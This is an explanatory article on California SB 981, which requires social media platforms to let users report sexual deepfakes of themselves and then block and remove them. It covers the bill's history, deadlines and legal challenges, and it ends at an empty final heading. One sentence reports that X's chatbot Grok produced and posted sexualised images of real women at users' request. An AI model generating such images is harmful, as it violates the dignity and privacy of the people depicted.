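# California SB 981: the duty of social media platforms to take reports of sexual deepfakes and remove them

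## The gap in California law and the two bills of 2024

SB 981 is a California law that requires social media platforms to let users report sexual deepfakes of themselves. A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with digital tools, that appears to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. The platform must hide the reported item from public view while it reviews the report, and must remove the item if the report has a reasonable basis. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 19 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

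Governor Newsom signed two related bills on the same day as SB 981. SB 926, also by Senator Aisha Wahab, made it a crime to distribute a realistic sexual deepfake under certain conditions. SB 942 requires providers of widely used generative AI systems to embed hidden markers of origin in their output and offer a free tool to detect them, according to *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed SB 942's start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

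### Why legislators acted in 2024

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", a branch of AI, and "fake". Early sexual deepfakes mostly put the face of an actress or model onto another woman's body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 981* (2024). Generative AI made them far easier to produce, and by 2024 cheap "nudification" phone apps could turn a photograph of a clothed person into a convincing nude.

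In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across several platforms. *Senator Aisha Wahab's Digital Identity Theft Bill Sent to Governor's Desk*, a press release from the senator's office, reports that one video drew over 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours on X, formerly Twitter, though the legislative committees described images. Wahab mentioned Swift when she presented SB 926 to a Senate committee in April, according to the Courthouse News article *California legislative committee approves deepfake bill*. When Newsom signed SB 981, Wahab argued that ordinary people don't have the fame that gets such material removed from the internet within a day.

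The other cases came from California schools. Students at a Beverly Hills middle school allegedly used an AI app to put classmates' faces on generated nude bodies and shared the pictures. The district investigated and expelled them, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 926* (2024). Superintendent Michael Bregy wrote that there were 16 eighth-grade victims and five "egregiously involved" students. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 981* (2024) takes these numbers from a Daily Mail article about a later case, at Fairfax High School. Laguna Beach High School was investigating AI-generated images of its students by the start of April.

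The statistics in the legislative record are weaker than the cases. Supporters of both bills relied on Sensity AI, a company that has tracked deepfake videos since December 2018, for the claim that 90 to 95 per cent of deepfakes online are nonconsensual pornography and that about 90 per cent of this shows women. Wahab's office dates the claim to 2021, before image generators became widely available. A 2019 count found that 96 per cent of deepfakes were sexual, and nearly all of these showed women who work in entertainment. It came from the same company, then called Deeptrace, so the two figures are not independent. The Assembly committee also repeated a figure from RAINN, an organisation that works against sexual assault, of more than 100,000 deepfake images and videos posted every day, but its footnote cites an ABC News story of 26 January 2024, not a study. The record therefore contains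 decent evidence that most targets were women, but very little evidence of how many Californians had become victims.

### What a victim could do before 2025

A victim could sue. Section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, which the Legislature enacted in 2019, gave a right of action to a person who appeared, through digital alteration, in a sexual performance that they never gave. It reached two kinds of defendant:

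- someone who created the material and intentionally disclosed it, if they knew or reasonably should have known that the person shown had not consented;
- someone who intentionally disclosed material that another person had made, if they actually knew that the person shown had not consented to its creation.

The section exempted disclosures made while reporting a crime, during police work or in legal proceedings. It also exempted material of legitimate public concern, works of political or newsworthy value, and commentary or criticism that the state or federal constitution protects.

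George Gascón, then District Attorney of Los Angeles County and the sponsor of SB 981, claimed that victims had previously had "no recourse". The quotation comes from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Governor Gavin Newsom Signs Groundbreaking LADA-Sponsored AI Porn Bills Into Law* (2024), and it goes too far, since section 1708.86 had been on the books for years. His letter to the Assembly committee was closer to the truth: it spoke of "a smattering of existing civil and criminal laws". The practical trouble with a lawsuit was that the victim had to find out who had made or posted the image, and then had to pay for a case and wait for it to finish. (Newsom signed a bill to strengthen the section against nudification apps, AB 621, in October 2025, as Contra Costa News' *Governor Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025) reported.)

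Criminal prosecution was even harder. California outlawed "revenge porn" in 2013, in what is now section 647(j)(4) of the Penal Code, and extended the crime to selfies a year later. In early 2024, a prosecutor had to prove that the defendant intentionally distributed an intimate image of an identifiable person, that the two had agreed or understood that the image would stay private, that the defendant knew or should have known that distributing it would cause serious emotional distress, and that the person suffered that distress.

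That wording fits a former partner who betrays a confidence, but it does not fit a deepfake. The victim of a deepfake usually does not know that the image exists, so there is no understanding to breach. The body in the image is also not hers. Courthouse News reported that a speaker at the April hearing told senators that prosecutors could not convict over a deepfake because the body part or sex act in it is not real. The Legislature has since widened the revenge porn crime to cover images that the distributor secretly recorded or took from the victim's accounts without permission, but those are also real images.

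Lawsuits and prosecutions of this kind could not reach the company that hosted the picture because of Section 230, a federal law of 1996. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides, and it bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with that rule. Unlike a newspaper, which can be liable for a defamatory letter it chooses to print, a platform is generally not liable for a defamatory post, even after the victim complains. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court described the result as "blanket immunity from tort liability for online republication of third party content". The Assembly committee quoted a 2023 law review article, according to which the large platforms have "no duty to respond to takedown notices", even when the content is a continuing tort or crime.

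Section 230 also protects a platform that removes offensive material in good faith, so companies were free to help if they wished, and several did. Reddit banned nonconsensual nude images in early 2015, Twitter and Facebook soon followed, and Google agreed later that year to honour requests to remove such images from its search results. But these were company policies. A victim whose report went unanswered could rarely do anything about it. (Section 230 is also a main ground of objection to SB 981 itself.)

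### An earlier reporting duty, for images of children

California had already passed a law in 2023, AB 1394, requiring platforms to act on reports of child sexual abuse material. It took effect on the same day as SB 981. According to the summary in the California Assembly's *AB 1946* (2026), platforms must give minors a way to report such material in which they appear, keep the reporter informed and permanently block the material, generally within 30 days of the report.

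SB 981 largely follows AB 1394 and extends its approach to adults, but covers only digitally created or altered material. Both laws require the report to come from the person depicted, and both ordinarily give the platform about a month to decide. They differ most in their penalties. A platform that breaches AB 1394 owes the reporting user actual damages plus statutory damages of up to $250,000 per violation, while SB 981 contains no penalty of its own and depends on California's general statute against unlawful business practices.

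AB 1946, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, widened the gap between the two by rewriting the AB 1394 procedure. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1946* (2026), gives platforms 48 hours to block reported material, or up to 10 days in circumstances beyond their control. It expressly covers AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones, and it lets any California user report material, whether or not they are the child in the picture. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 under the usual rule for California bills.

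### The crime that SB 926 created

SB 926 added a second clause to the revenge porn section. The text in force, as WomensLaw's *647. Disorderly conduct* reproduces it, has these elements:

1. The defendant intentionally created the image and distributed it or caused its distribution. Showing it in public or giving someone a copy counts as distribution.
2. The image depicts an intimate body part of another identifiable person, or depicts that person in one of the listed sexual acts. "Identifiable" means that someone, including the victim, could recognise the victim.
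3. The manner of its creation would lead a reasonable person to believe that it is an authentic image of that person.
4. The defendant knew or should have known that distribution would cause serious emotional distress.
5. The person depicted suffered that distress.

The clause does not apply to anyone who was under 18 at the time of the offence.

The Legislature added some of these limits in response to criticism of an earlier draft. The March 2024 version covered any distribution of a digitally altered sexual image by someone who knew or should have known that the person shown had not consented to the distribution. Staff of the Senate Committee on Public Safety pointed out that this would cover images that nobody took for real, and people who shared a fake believing it was authentic. They warned that the bill could be challenged as overbroad under the First Amendment. The Legislature then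 added the reasonable-person test and, in a further amendment, the words "create and" before "distribute", as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 926* (2024) show.

The second change narrowed the crime considerably. On the most natural reading, it does not cover someone who forwards a deepfake that another person made, even if they know it is fake, or someone who makes one but does not share it.

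The exemption for minors was added last and was not in the version that the Assembly committee analysed for its 2 July hearing. It prevents prosecutors from charging eighth-graders like those in Beverly Hills with the new crime, although committee staff had cited those students' conduct as evidence of the problem. Schools can still discipline such students, and the committees' summaries of section 1708.86 include no comparable exemption.

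A first offence under SB 926 is a misdemeanour that carries up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, according to Shouse Law, a criminal defence firm. The maximum rises to one year and $2,000 if the victim was a minor, or if the defendant has already violated the same subdivision, which also covers hidden cameras and other invasions of privacy. Like the older revenge porn crime, the new offence exempts distribution in the course of reporting unlawful activity, to comply with a subpoena or court order, in a lawful public proceeding, or in relation to a matter of public concern or public interest. A victim's fame does not by itself make an image a matter of public concern.

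The law's two most prominent backers both described it as narrower than it is. Newsom's office announced that it applied to images "when intended to cause that person serious emotional distress", and Gascón's office wrote of distribution "with the intent to cause serious emotional distress". Neither the enacted text nor its official digest requires that intent, and both use "knows or should know". The distributor must share the image intentionally but need not intend harm. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke, sincerely expecting her to laugh, is guilty if he should have known it would cause her serious distress and it does. Shouse Law makes the same mistake, listing a lack of intent to cause distress as a defence on a page that prints the statute in full.

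In *People v. Iniguez* (2016), a California appellate court upheld an earlier version of the revenge porn crime against a free speech challenge. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 926* (2024), the court did so because that version required an intent to cause serious emotional distress, which excluded accidents and mistakes, and because it covered only images that the parties understood to be private. The bill itself has neither limit. A court might well uphold it anyway because it requires actual distress and has a public-interest exception, but *Iniguez* does not settle the question.

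### One image under both laws

Suppose a man in Sacramento copies a photograph from a former colleague's profile, runs it through a nudification app and posts the result on a social media platform where she also has an account. She finds the image, which she did not consent to.

| | SB 926 | SB 981 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the legal duty | The man who made and posted the image | The platform that hosts it |
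| Who starts the process | Police and prosecutors | The woman, through the platform's reporting mechanism |
| Proof needed | Every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including her serious distress | A reasonable basis to believe that the item is a sexual deepfake of her, made without her consent |
| Result | Jail, a fine or both | A temporary block during the review, then removal |

Because SB 926 only punishes the offender, the image could still be online on the day he is convicted. SB 981 gets the image off the platform, but it does not punish him or make him delete his own copy. It also works much faster than a prosecution. Gascón told the Assembly committee that a criminal case takes months, and sometimes more than a year, to reach a verdict, and he gave this as a reason to pass SB 981 as well as SB 926.

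With small changes to the facts, only one of the two laws helps her. If the man emails the picture to her colleagues and never posts it, SB 926 applies and SB 981 does not. If the poster is 15, or is a stranger who reposted the picture from elsewhere, SB 926 does not apply, but she can still report the image under SB 981. She can also report it if the poster is anonymous and the police never trace him, because a report does not depend on knowing who posted the image. But if she has no account with the platform, SB 981 does not require it to offer her a way to report.

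## What a platform must do when a user reports a sexual deepfake

SB 981 consists of two sections, one of definitions and one of duties. The definitions, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22670*, determine which images a person can report and which companies must respond. A user reports "sexually explicit digital identity theft", which means the posting of covered material on a social media platform. Covered material must pass all three of these tests:

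1. It is an image or video "created or altered through digitization" that a reasonable person would take to show an intimate body part of an identifiable person, or an identifiable person masturbating or engaged in intercourse, sodomy, oral copulation or sexual penetration.
2. The person who reports it is the person it depicts, and that person did not consent to the use of their likeness in it.
3. The platform displays, stores or hosts it.

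SB 981 covers only images and video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice or an explicit story about a real woman. Its list of sexual content is also shorter than those in some newer laws. California's AB 1946, the 2026 law on sexual images of children, includes the display of bodily sexual fluids on a person. SB 981 leaves this out, so it does not cover a fake that shows semen on the face of a clothed woman. It probably does not cover a fake that puts a woman in a bikini either, though this is less certain because the chapter never defines "intimate body part".

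Unlike SB 926, SB 981 does not expressly require that a reasonable person would believe the image is authentic. Its test concerns what the image appears to show, so a photorealistic fake with "AI-generated" stamped across it plausibly qualifies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 981 (Wahab)* (2024), suggested limiting the bill to "highly realistic and life-like" images, but the enacted text has no such limit. It is less clear whether cartoons qualify. A platform could argue that no reasonable person mistakes a drawing for an image of someone's body, and the victim could answer that a drawing of her is still an image of her.

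The relevant consent is to the use of a person's likeness in the material, not to its posting. Suppose a woman lets her boyfriend make a nude of her with an AI tool, and he posts it after they separate. She could argue that she agreed only to a private picture, but the law's wording favors the opposite reading.

### Whether real photographs count

The Legislature excluded images with only minor alterations, such as changes to brightness or contrast, that leave the apparent content much the same. A real nude photograph that someone has merely brightened is therefore excluded. A completely unaltered one could still be covered, because the law also applies to images "created" through digitization, which it does not define. Digitization ordinarily means turning something into digital form, as a phone camera does. On a literal reading, every intimate photograph taken on a phone would qualify,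 and SB 981 would cover ordinary revenge porn.

That reading is probably wrong. It would require a platform to remove an unaltered real photograph but not one that the poster had brightened, and it is hard to see why a legislature would want that. Section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, the 2019 deepfake statute, also uses the word more narrowly. It protects people who appear, "as a result of digitization", to give a performance that they never gave, or who appear in an altered depiction. A separate section, 1708.85, covers real images, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1142 (Becker)* (2026) explains.

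The bill's history also suggests that it covers only fake images. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 981 (Wahab)* (2024) justified one set of amendments as ensuring that the bill targeted "actual nonconsensual deepfakes". To cover both real and fake images in AB 1946, the Legislature wrote "whether through a digital forgery or otherwise".

A court could prefer the literal text, and a platform that cannot tell real photographs from fakes may remove both. But a victim whose real photograph is online should not count on SB 981, though the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both real and fake images. A platform that applies SB 981's distinction also has to find out whether the body in the picture is really the victim's, and she may be the only person who can tell the platform.

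### Which companies have the duty

SB 981 uses the definition of "social media platform" in the California Legislature's *Section § 22675*. The service must be public or semipublic, have users in California, and exist in substantial part to let users interact socially with each other. It must also let users create a profile, build a list of connections and post content that other users can see. Email or direct messaging alone is not enough, and a workplace tool open only to a company's staff does not count.

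Facebook, Instagram and X fit this description. A search engine does not, and neither does a website whose owner publishes sexual deepfakes but doesn't offer profiles or lists of connections.

SB 981 has no size threshold, so a hobby forum with profiles and friend lists has the same deadlines as Facebook. The law borrows the definition of one term from section 22675, which is in a chapter on terms of service. That chapter exempts companies with gross revenue below $100 million in the preceding calendar year, but the exemption applies only to "this chapter", and SB 981 is in a separate one. The California Legislature adds a size limit to this definition when it wants one, as it did in *Civil Code section 3273.90*, which includes the $100 million figure.

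SB 981 exempts end-to-end encrypted messaging, whether it is a stand-alone service or part of a larger platform. Only the sender and the recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the company cannot see a picture unless one of them passes it on. A company that runs both a public feed and encrypted chats must still handle reports about the feed.

The law also exempts any service owned or operated by a nonprofit that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers charities and similar organisations. This exemption does not cover other nonprofits, such as trade associations.

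A sexual deepfake sent in an unencrypted private message may be covered material, because the platform stores the message. But the platform only has to hide and remove material from public view, and a private message was never in public view. AB 1946 expressly lets users report material in unencrypted messages, but it covers only sexual images of children.

### The report and its deadlines

California Business and Professions Code section 22671 sets out the platform's duties. The first is to provide a reporting mechanism that is "reasonably accessible" to California residents who have an account. The section does not prescribe a form or a separate button. AB 1946 will require a "clear and conspicuous" mechanism without dark patterns (designs that steer users away from what they want to do), but SB 981 does not. An option in the platform's ordinary reporting menu would probably be enough if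 users can find it.

The platform must collect enough information to find the item and contact the reporting user. The user does not have to swear an oath or prove her identity, although nothing forbids the platform from asking for proof. If a platform required a passport scan, someone could argue that its reporting mechanism was not reasonably accessible.

The user has to report through the platform's reporting mechanism, because the law defines a reporting user as someone who does so. An email to the support desk or a lawyer's letter to head office does not start the deadlines.

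Suppose the woman in Sacramento reports the fake nude at noon on 1 March and the platform takes the full 48 hours to confirm that it has received her report.

| Step | Time allowed | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of receipt | 48 hours from receipt of the report | Noon on 3 March |
| Written update on the platform's handling of the report | 7 days from the confirmation | 10 March |
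| Determination | 30 days from the confirmation | 2 April |
| Determination, if circumstances beyond the platform's reasonable control prevent it from meeting the ordinary deadline | 60 days from the first report | 30 April |
| Removal, if the report has a reasonable basis | Immediately | The day of the determination |

A platform that needs the extension must tell her promptly in writing, within 48 hours of knowing that a delay is likely. If it realises at noon on 28 March that it will probably miss the 2 April deadline, it has until noon on 30 March to send the notice.

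The law does not define circumstances beyond a platform's reasonable control. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026) discusses a similar phrase and gives the example of an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, that disables a platform's reporting system. A backlog caused by hiring too few reviewers would be much harder to excuse.

In the Sacramento case the extension adds 28 days. The ordinary 30-day period starts when the platform confirms the report, but the extended 60-day period starts when the platform receives it. If the platform confirms the report *c* days after receiving it, the ordinary deadline falls on day 30 + *c* and the extended deadline on day 60, so the extension adds 30 − *c* days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the extension as "an extra 30 days", which is correct only if the platform confirms the report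 on the day it arrives.

The mismatch may be a drafting mistake. AB 1394, the 2023 law on child sexual abuse material, counts both periods from the first report (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 3273.66*), so the extension adds exactly 30 days. The extension clause in SB 981 follows that law almost word for word. The drafters may have copied it and changed when the ordinary period starts without adjusting the extended one.

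The 7-day and 30-day periods both run from the platform's confirmation. This makes little difference if the platform confirms within 48 hours, but if it never confirms, on a literal reading the periods would never begin. The law contains no fallback date, although a court would be unlikely to let the platform benefit from breaking the 48-hour rule.

AB 1946 changed only the Civil Code, not these deadlines. From January 2027, a platform will ordinarily have to give a 17-year-old who reports a sexual deepfake of herself a final answer within seven days, but it will still have 30 days from the confirmation to decide an 18-year-old's report.

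### The determination and removal

The platform must decide whether there is a "reasonable basis to believe" that the report is correct, which is a much lower standard than proof. A reviewer can look at the picture and compare the face with the user's profile photographs, but cannot tell from them whether the user consented. The user's statement will often be the only evidence about consent. That statement is probably a reasonable basis unless the platform has contrary evidence, such as signs that the user posted the picture.

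If the platform finds a reasonable basis to believe the item is a sexual deepfake, it must immediately remove it from public view. The enacted text does not require the platform to delete the file from its servers, and it does not use the word "permanently", although the Assembly committee called this permanent removal. Keeping the file may help the victim, since the police could need it for a prosecution under SB 926.

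### When the temporary block begins

For most victims the temporary block matters more than the final decision, because it is supposed to hide the picture while they wait. The platform must block the item "pending a determination", but the law sets no deadline for starting the block. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the law as requiring an immediate block, and expected platforms to take content down "based solely on a report".

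The wording gives that reading some support, since a determination is pending from the moment the report arrives. A platform could reply that the Legislature wrote "immediately" into the duty to remove but left it out of the duty to block. It also needs some time to find the item. The law sets no deadline for blocking, though a platform could easily defend a delay of an hour and would struggle to defend one of a week. The lack of a deadline matters because a deepfake can draw millions of views within a day, as deepfakes of Taylor Swift did.

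The law is also unclear about which items a platform must block. An early version of the bill covered anything the reporting user reasonably believed met the tests. Under the enacted definition, the picture must actually depict her without her consent, regardless of what she believes. Read literally, the law does not require a platform to block an item that turns out to be something else, and a platform sure that a report was false could leave the picture up at its own risk. Both committees nevertheless assumed that the block applies to whatever the user reports. This reading is more sensible, because the block is meant to hide the item before anyone has decided whether the report is correct.

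### Gaps in the procedure

The platform does not have to tell the reporting user what it decided. It must send her only a confirmation, one update and notice of any delay, whereas AB 1394 requires an update every seven days and then a final written determination. The woman in Sacramento might receive her last message on 10 March. She could not learn the decision by looking for the picture, because a blocked picture and a removed one look the same to the public.

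SB 981 gives the person who posted the picture no procedural rights. The platform does not have to tell them about the report, ask for their side or hear an appeal. If the platform rejects the report, its duty to block the picture ends, but it has no duty to put the picture back. The law also has no penalty for false reports.

Suppose a woman signs a release to appear in an AI-made erotic film, falls out with the director and reports the film, denying that she consented. The platform would have to hide the film during its review, which could last up to 60 days, and SB 981 would not entitle the director to show anyone the release. Federal copyright law protects posters better, because it lets them contest a takedown with a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly misrepresent an infringement liable for damages. The Senate committee warned that SB 981 would probably lead platforms to block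 some protected speech, at least temporarily.

SB 981 only requires a platform to remove the reported post. If ten accounts repost the deepfake, the victim has to find and report all ten posts, and each report starts its own set of deadlines. If the deepfake appears on another platform, the victim has to report it there too. AB 1394, by contrast, requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove other copies of the same material.

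Under SB 981, only the person depicted can report covered material. Platforms may choose to act on reports from anyone else, but the law does not require them to. This excludes a lawyer acting for a client, a friend helping someone who cannot bear to look at the picture, and a widower trying to remove a fake of his late wife.

The account requirement also excludes people without an account, including those who left social media because of abuse. They could open an account to report, but they would have to give their personal details to the company that hosts the picture. On its *US Take It Down Act* page, X invites people without an account to submit reports under the federal law, so the requirement is not technically necessary.

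Senator Josh Becker's 2026 bill, SB 1142, would have filled some of these gaps. Its April version applied SB 981's definition of covered material to nonconsensual intimate images. It would also have let people report unlawful digital replicas to large platforms even if the person depicted had no account. The platform would have had 48 hours to review the report and either remove the content or explain in writing why it had not. In April, Becker agreed to drop many of the removal provisions because of concerns that they would restrict protected speech. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1142* (2026).

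## Supporters, opponents and the legal objections

SB 981 began as a bill about retail theft. The version introduced on 29 January 2024 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 981*, 2024) only declared an intent to legislate on when police may arrest someone for a theft they did not see. Senator Wahab replaced that text with a reporting duty for platforms on 20 March, and the bill changed four more times before it passed.

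| Version | Who could report | Time to decide | Copies that nobody had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | A user who was a California resident | No review stage | Reasonable efforts to remove and block them |
| 22 April | Anyone located in California | 14 days from the confirmation | Reasonable efforts to remove and block them |
| 2 May | Anyone located in California | 14 days from the confirmation | Reasonable efforts to remove and block them |
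| 21 June | A California resident with an account | 30 days from the confirmation, or at most 60 from the first report | No duty |

The March version was the harshest on platforms, requiring them to permanently block any item that a user reasonably believed was a sexual deepfake of them. The April version added the temporary block and the 14-day decision. The May version dropped the reference to the user's belief and let a platform keep an item up unless the platform found a reasonable basis for the report.

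The June amendments mostly favoured the platforms. They more than doubled the time platforms have to decide on a report and removed the duty to look for unreported copies. They also changed who could report. The April text covered people who were in California, including tourists, whereas the final law covers Californians with an account, even when they are out of state. The California Legislature's text of 5 August made few further changes, mainly adding "sexually explicit" to the term "digital identity theft".

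Nobody voted against the bill at any stage, according to LegiScan's *CA SB981*. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 11–0 on 30 April and the full Senate 36–0 on 13 May. The Assembly privacy committee approved it 10–0 on 2 July and the full Assembly 73–0 on 12 August. A week later the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, 40–0.

### Who supported the bill

In April the bill had no registered supporters, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Sexually explicit digital images* (2024) listed its author as the only sponsor. By July the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office was the sponsor, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Sexually explicit digital images* (2024) listed 27 supporters. Most were police and sheriffs' associations. The list also included Snap, which runs Snapchat, and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies,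 but no organisation for victims of sexual abuse.

The two industry supporters appeared on the record after the June amendments. To explain their support, the committee suggested that some platforms already had effective takedown procedures, so the law would require little of them. Neither the committee nor the part of Snap's letter that it quoted attributed the support to the amendments.

Snap's letter fits that suggestion. The company told the committee that its rules already banned sharing intimate images without consent, and that victims could report them in the app, through its support site or by direct message on X. Staff reviewed reports about private messages as well as public posts.

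Snap also worked with StopNCII, a nonprofit service that lets a victim create a "hash" of an image, a string of characters computed from the picture. A company can compare this hash with those of pictures on its own service. Snap searched for matches and deleted any that broke its rules. The practice Snap described went further than SB 981 in this respect, since the final law does not require a platform to look for copies. However, the letter referred to victims' "most personal and private photos and videos", and the quoted passages do not mention deepfakes.

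The committee did not quote TechNet's reasons for supporting SB 981. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026) records that TechNet opposed another takedown bill, Senator Becker's SB 1142, in 2026. That bill had a much shorter deadline and penalties of up to $50,000 a day.

### Who opposed it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, opposed SB 981 in both houses. It argued that the bill violated the First Amendment and conflicted with Section 230.

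Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, took a milder position in April. It objected to the words "permanently block" because users can repost a blocked picture and no platform can guarantee that it will stay off. The group pointed out that legislators had fixed the same problem in AB 1394, the 2023 law on child sexual abuse material, by limiting the phrase to the reported post. Wahab agreed to require a permanent block only for a reported item, and only where the report had a reasonable basis. Oakland Privacy then agreed to become neutral, which left EFF as the only registered opponent in July.

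### The free speech objection

EFF's first objection was that the definition of covered material was vague. Its letter argued that coverage depended on "the personal judgment of the individual depicted", particularly on what the reporter believed a reasonable person would see. This was a fair criticism of the April text, but it was out of date by July because the May amendments had removed the reporter's belief from the definition. Elsewhere, however, the letter did discuss the later 60-day limit.

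EFF also argued that what is "reasonable" is subjective. This part of its objection still applies to the enacted law, but it is weak because judges and juries apply reasonable-person tests all the time, and SB 981 attaches the test to a short list of body parts and sexual acts. Some cases will be hard to judge, such as a drawing or a face that only resembles the victim's, but most nudified photographs will not be.

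The complaint that platforms will remove too much is more serious. A platform breaks the law by leaving up a real deepfake but not by removing a lawful picture. EFF predicted that platforms would therefore remove reported posts "with little review or investigation". The Senate committee largely conceded this about the temporary block, warning that platforms would probably hide some protected speech for a time.

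The June amendments made this problem worse by lengthening the time a lawful post can stay hidden. Under the April and May texts, the limit was about 16 days, with two for the platform to confirm the report and 14 for it to decide. The limit is now about 32 days, or 60 in exceptional circumstances. If the block works, the picture stays hidden during the longer review, so the delay does a victim little harm and mostly harms the person whose lawful post is under review.

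None of this makes the law unconstitutional by itself. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that single out speech for its content, which means the state must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. The Senate committee expected courts to treat SB 981 as such a law, because applying it requires examining what a picture shows.

The Assembly committee thought the bill could pass this test. It argued that preventing severe psychological harm to victims "unquestionably" serves a compelling interest, and that the bill covers a narrow class of images on one kind of service, where they spread quickly among the victim's family and colleagues. The committee also drew on the record of revenge porn laws. In *State v. Katz* (2022), the Indiana Supreme Court observed that nearly every state had such a law and that no constitutional challenge to one had ultimately succeeded.

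The Senate committee also cited Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar who had written in support of a 2019 California bill on sexual deepfakes. He argued that speech on purely private matters receives less protection, that sexual behaviour is about as private as a matter can be, and that fake depictions of it have little social value.

These are good arguments about the images, but they do not fully answer the objection to the procedure. In the revenge porn cases, a prosecutor had to prove the defendant guilty, whereas SB 981 makes a platform hide a picture before anyone has decided whether the report is true. A challenger could cite *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a film censorship board to hold back a film only briefly, and only if a court could promptly review the decision. The comparison is imperfect, because a platform is not a state censor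 and could have removed the picture anyway, but SB 981 provides for no judicial review.

The law also has no exception for satire or news. Suppose an artist posts a lifelike video of a governor in bed with an oil executive, as a comment on campaign donations. If the governor is a California resident with an account and reports it, the platform must hide the video and probably has to remove it. SB 926, by contrast, exempts distribution connected with a matter of public concern. A court could rule SB 981 unconstitutional as applied to that video without affecting its ordinary use against fake nudes of colleagues and classmates.

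### A ruling on election deepfakes

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal court in Sacramento has since struck down two other California deepfake laws from 2024, each on different grounds. Both laws concerned elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, brought the case, and X and others joined with their own suits.

AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, and it fell on free speech grounds. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), dated 29 August, Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections. He nevertheless found that the law failed strict scrutiny and was unconstitutionally vague. (The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2026 analysis attributes this ruling to the other law, AB 2655, which is a mistake.)

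SB 981 differs from AB 2839 in several ways that should help it:

- AB 2839 covered political speech, which has the strongest constitutional protection. Most sexual deepfakes have nothing to do with politics.
- It penalised fakes that harmed a candidate's prospects and left flattering ones alone, which the judge called viewpoint discrimination. SB 981 applies whether a fake is meant to insult or to flatter.
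- It let any recipient of the content sue. Only the person depicted can start the procedure under SB 981.
- Its idea of harm to "electoral prospects" had no clear boundary, while SB 981 lists body parts and sexual acts.

The remedy the court preferred would also do little for victims of sexual deepfakes. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, the judge faulted California for choosing censorship over counter-speech and fact-checking. A fact-check can correct a false belief about a candidate, but a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her gains much less from a label saying it is fake.

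The ruling still raises a concern about how SB 981 is drafted. AB 2839 failed in court even though it had an exception for labelled satire, and SB 981 has no satire exception.

### Section 230 and the duty to remove

Section 230 is a greater threat to SB 981 than the First Amendment. EFF argued that although the bill itself imposed no civil liability, anyone who thought a platform had failed to comply could sue it. The Assembly committee agreed that "this argument has merit" and countered only that TechNet and Snap supported the bill. That support may explain why some companies would not sue, but it is not a legal defence against one that does.

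The leading test comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted Yahoo profiles in her name, with nude photographs and her work contact details. She asked Yahoo to take them down but got no help until an executive promised to remove the profiles. They stayed up, and she sued.

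The court held that Section 230 protects a defendant when three conditions hold:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information comes from somebody else.

Barnes's negligence claim met all three conditions. She argued that Yahoo had undertaken to remove the profiles and had done so carelessly, but the court reasoned that removing content is what publishers do. Her claim over the broken promise survived because it rested on the promise rather than on Yahoo's role as a publisher.

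The duty to remove under SB 981 looks much like the negligence claim that failed. A social media platform is an interactive computer service, and the deepfake usually comes from a user. A lawsuit over the platform's failure to remove it would hold the platform responsible for continuing to publish it. The same reasoning applies to the temporary block, and probably also to the duty to make a determination, since whether to keep a post is an editorial decision.

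California could reply that SB 981 applies only after a report, so it holds a platform responsible for ignoring a known problem rather than for what its users post. Courts have mostly rejected that distinction, as the California Supreme Court did in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*.

The state could also point out that it wants an order to remove the picture, not damages. That distinction did not help the plaintiff in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). A trial court had found reviews on Yelp defamatory and ordered the site to remove them, but the California Supreme Court overturned that part of the order, with three of the seven justices relying on Section 230. If the immunity can block an order about reviews that a judge has already found defamatory, it is hard to see why it would allow an order about a picture that only the victim has reported.

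In early 2026, users of X were getting the platform's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women, which it posted on X. The third condition in *Barnes* may not hold when a platform's own AI tool makes the deepfake, because the platform may have helped to create it. The Senate Judiciary Committee took this view in 2026, while noting that no court had specifically addressed the issue. A platform could still point out that the user's prompt and photograph also contribute to the picture.

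*Barnes* may also help some victims, whatever happens to the statutory duty. If a platform's written update specifically promises to remove a picture and the victim relies on that promise, she may have a claim based on it. An automatic message saying that the platform is looking into her report would not be enough.

### Section 230 and the duty to take reports

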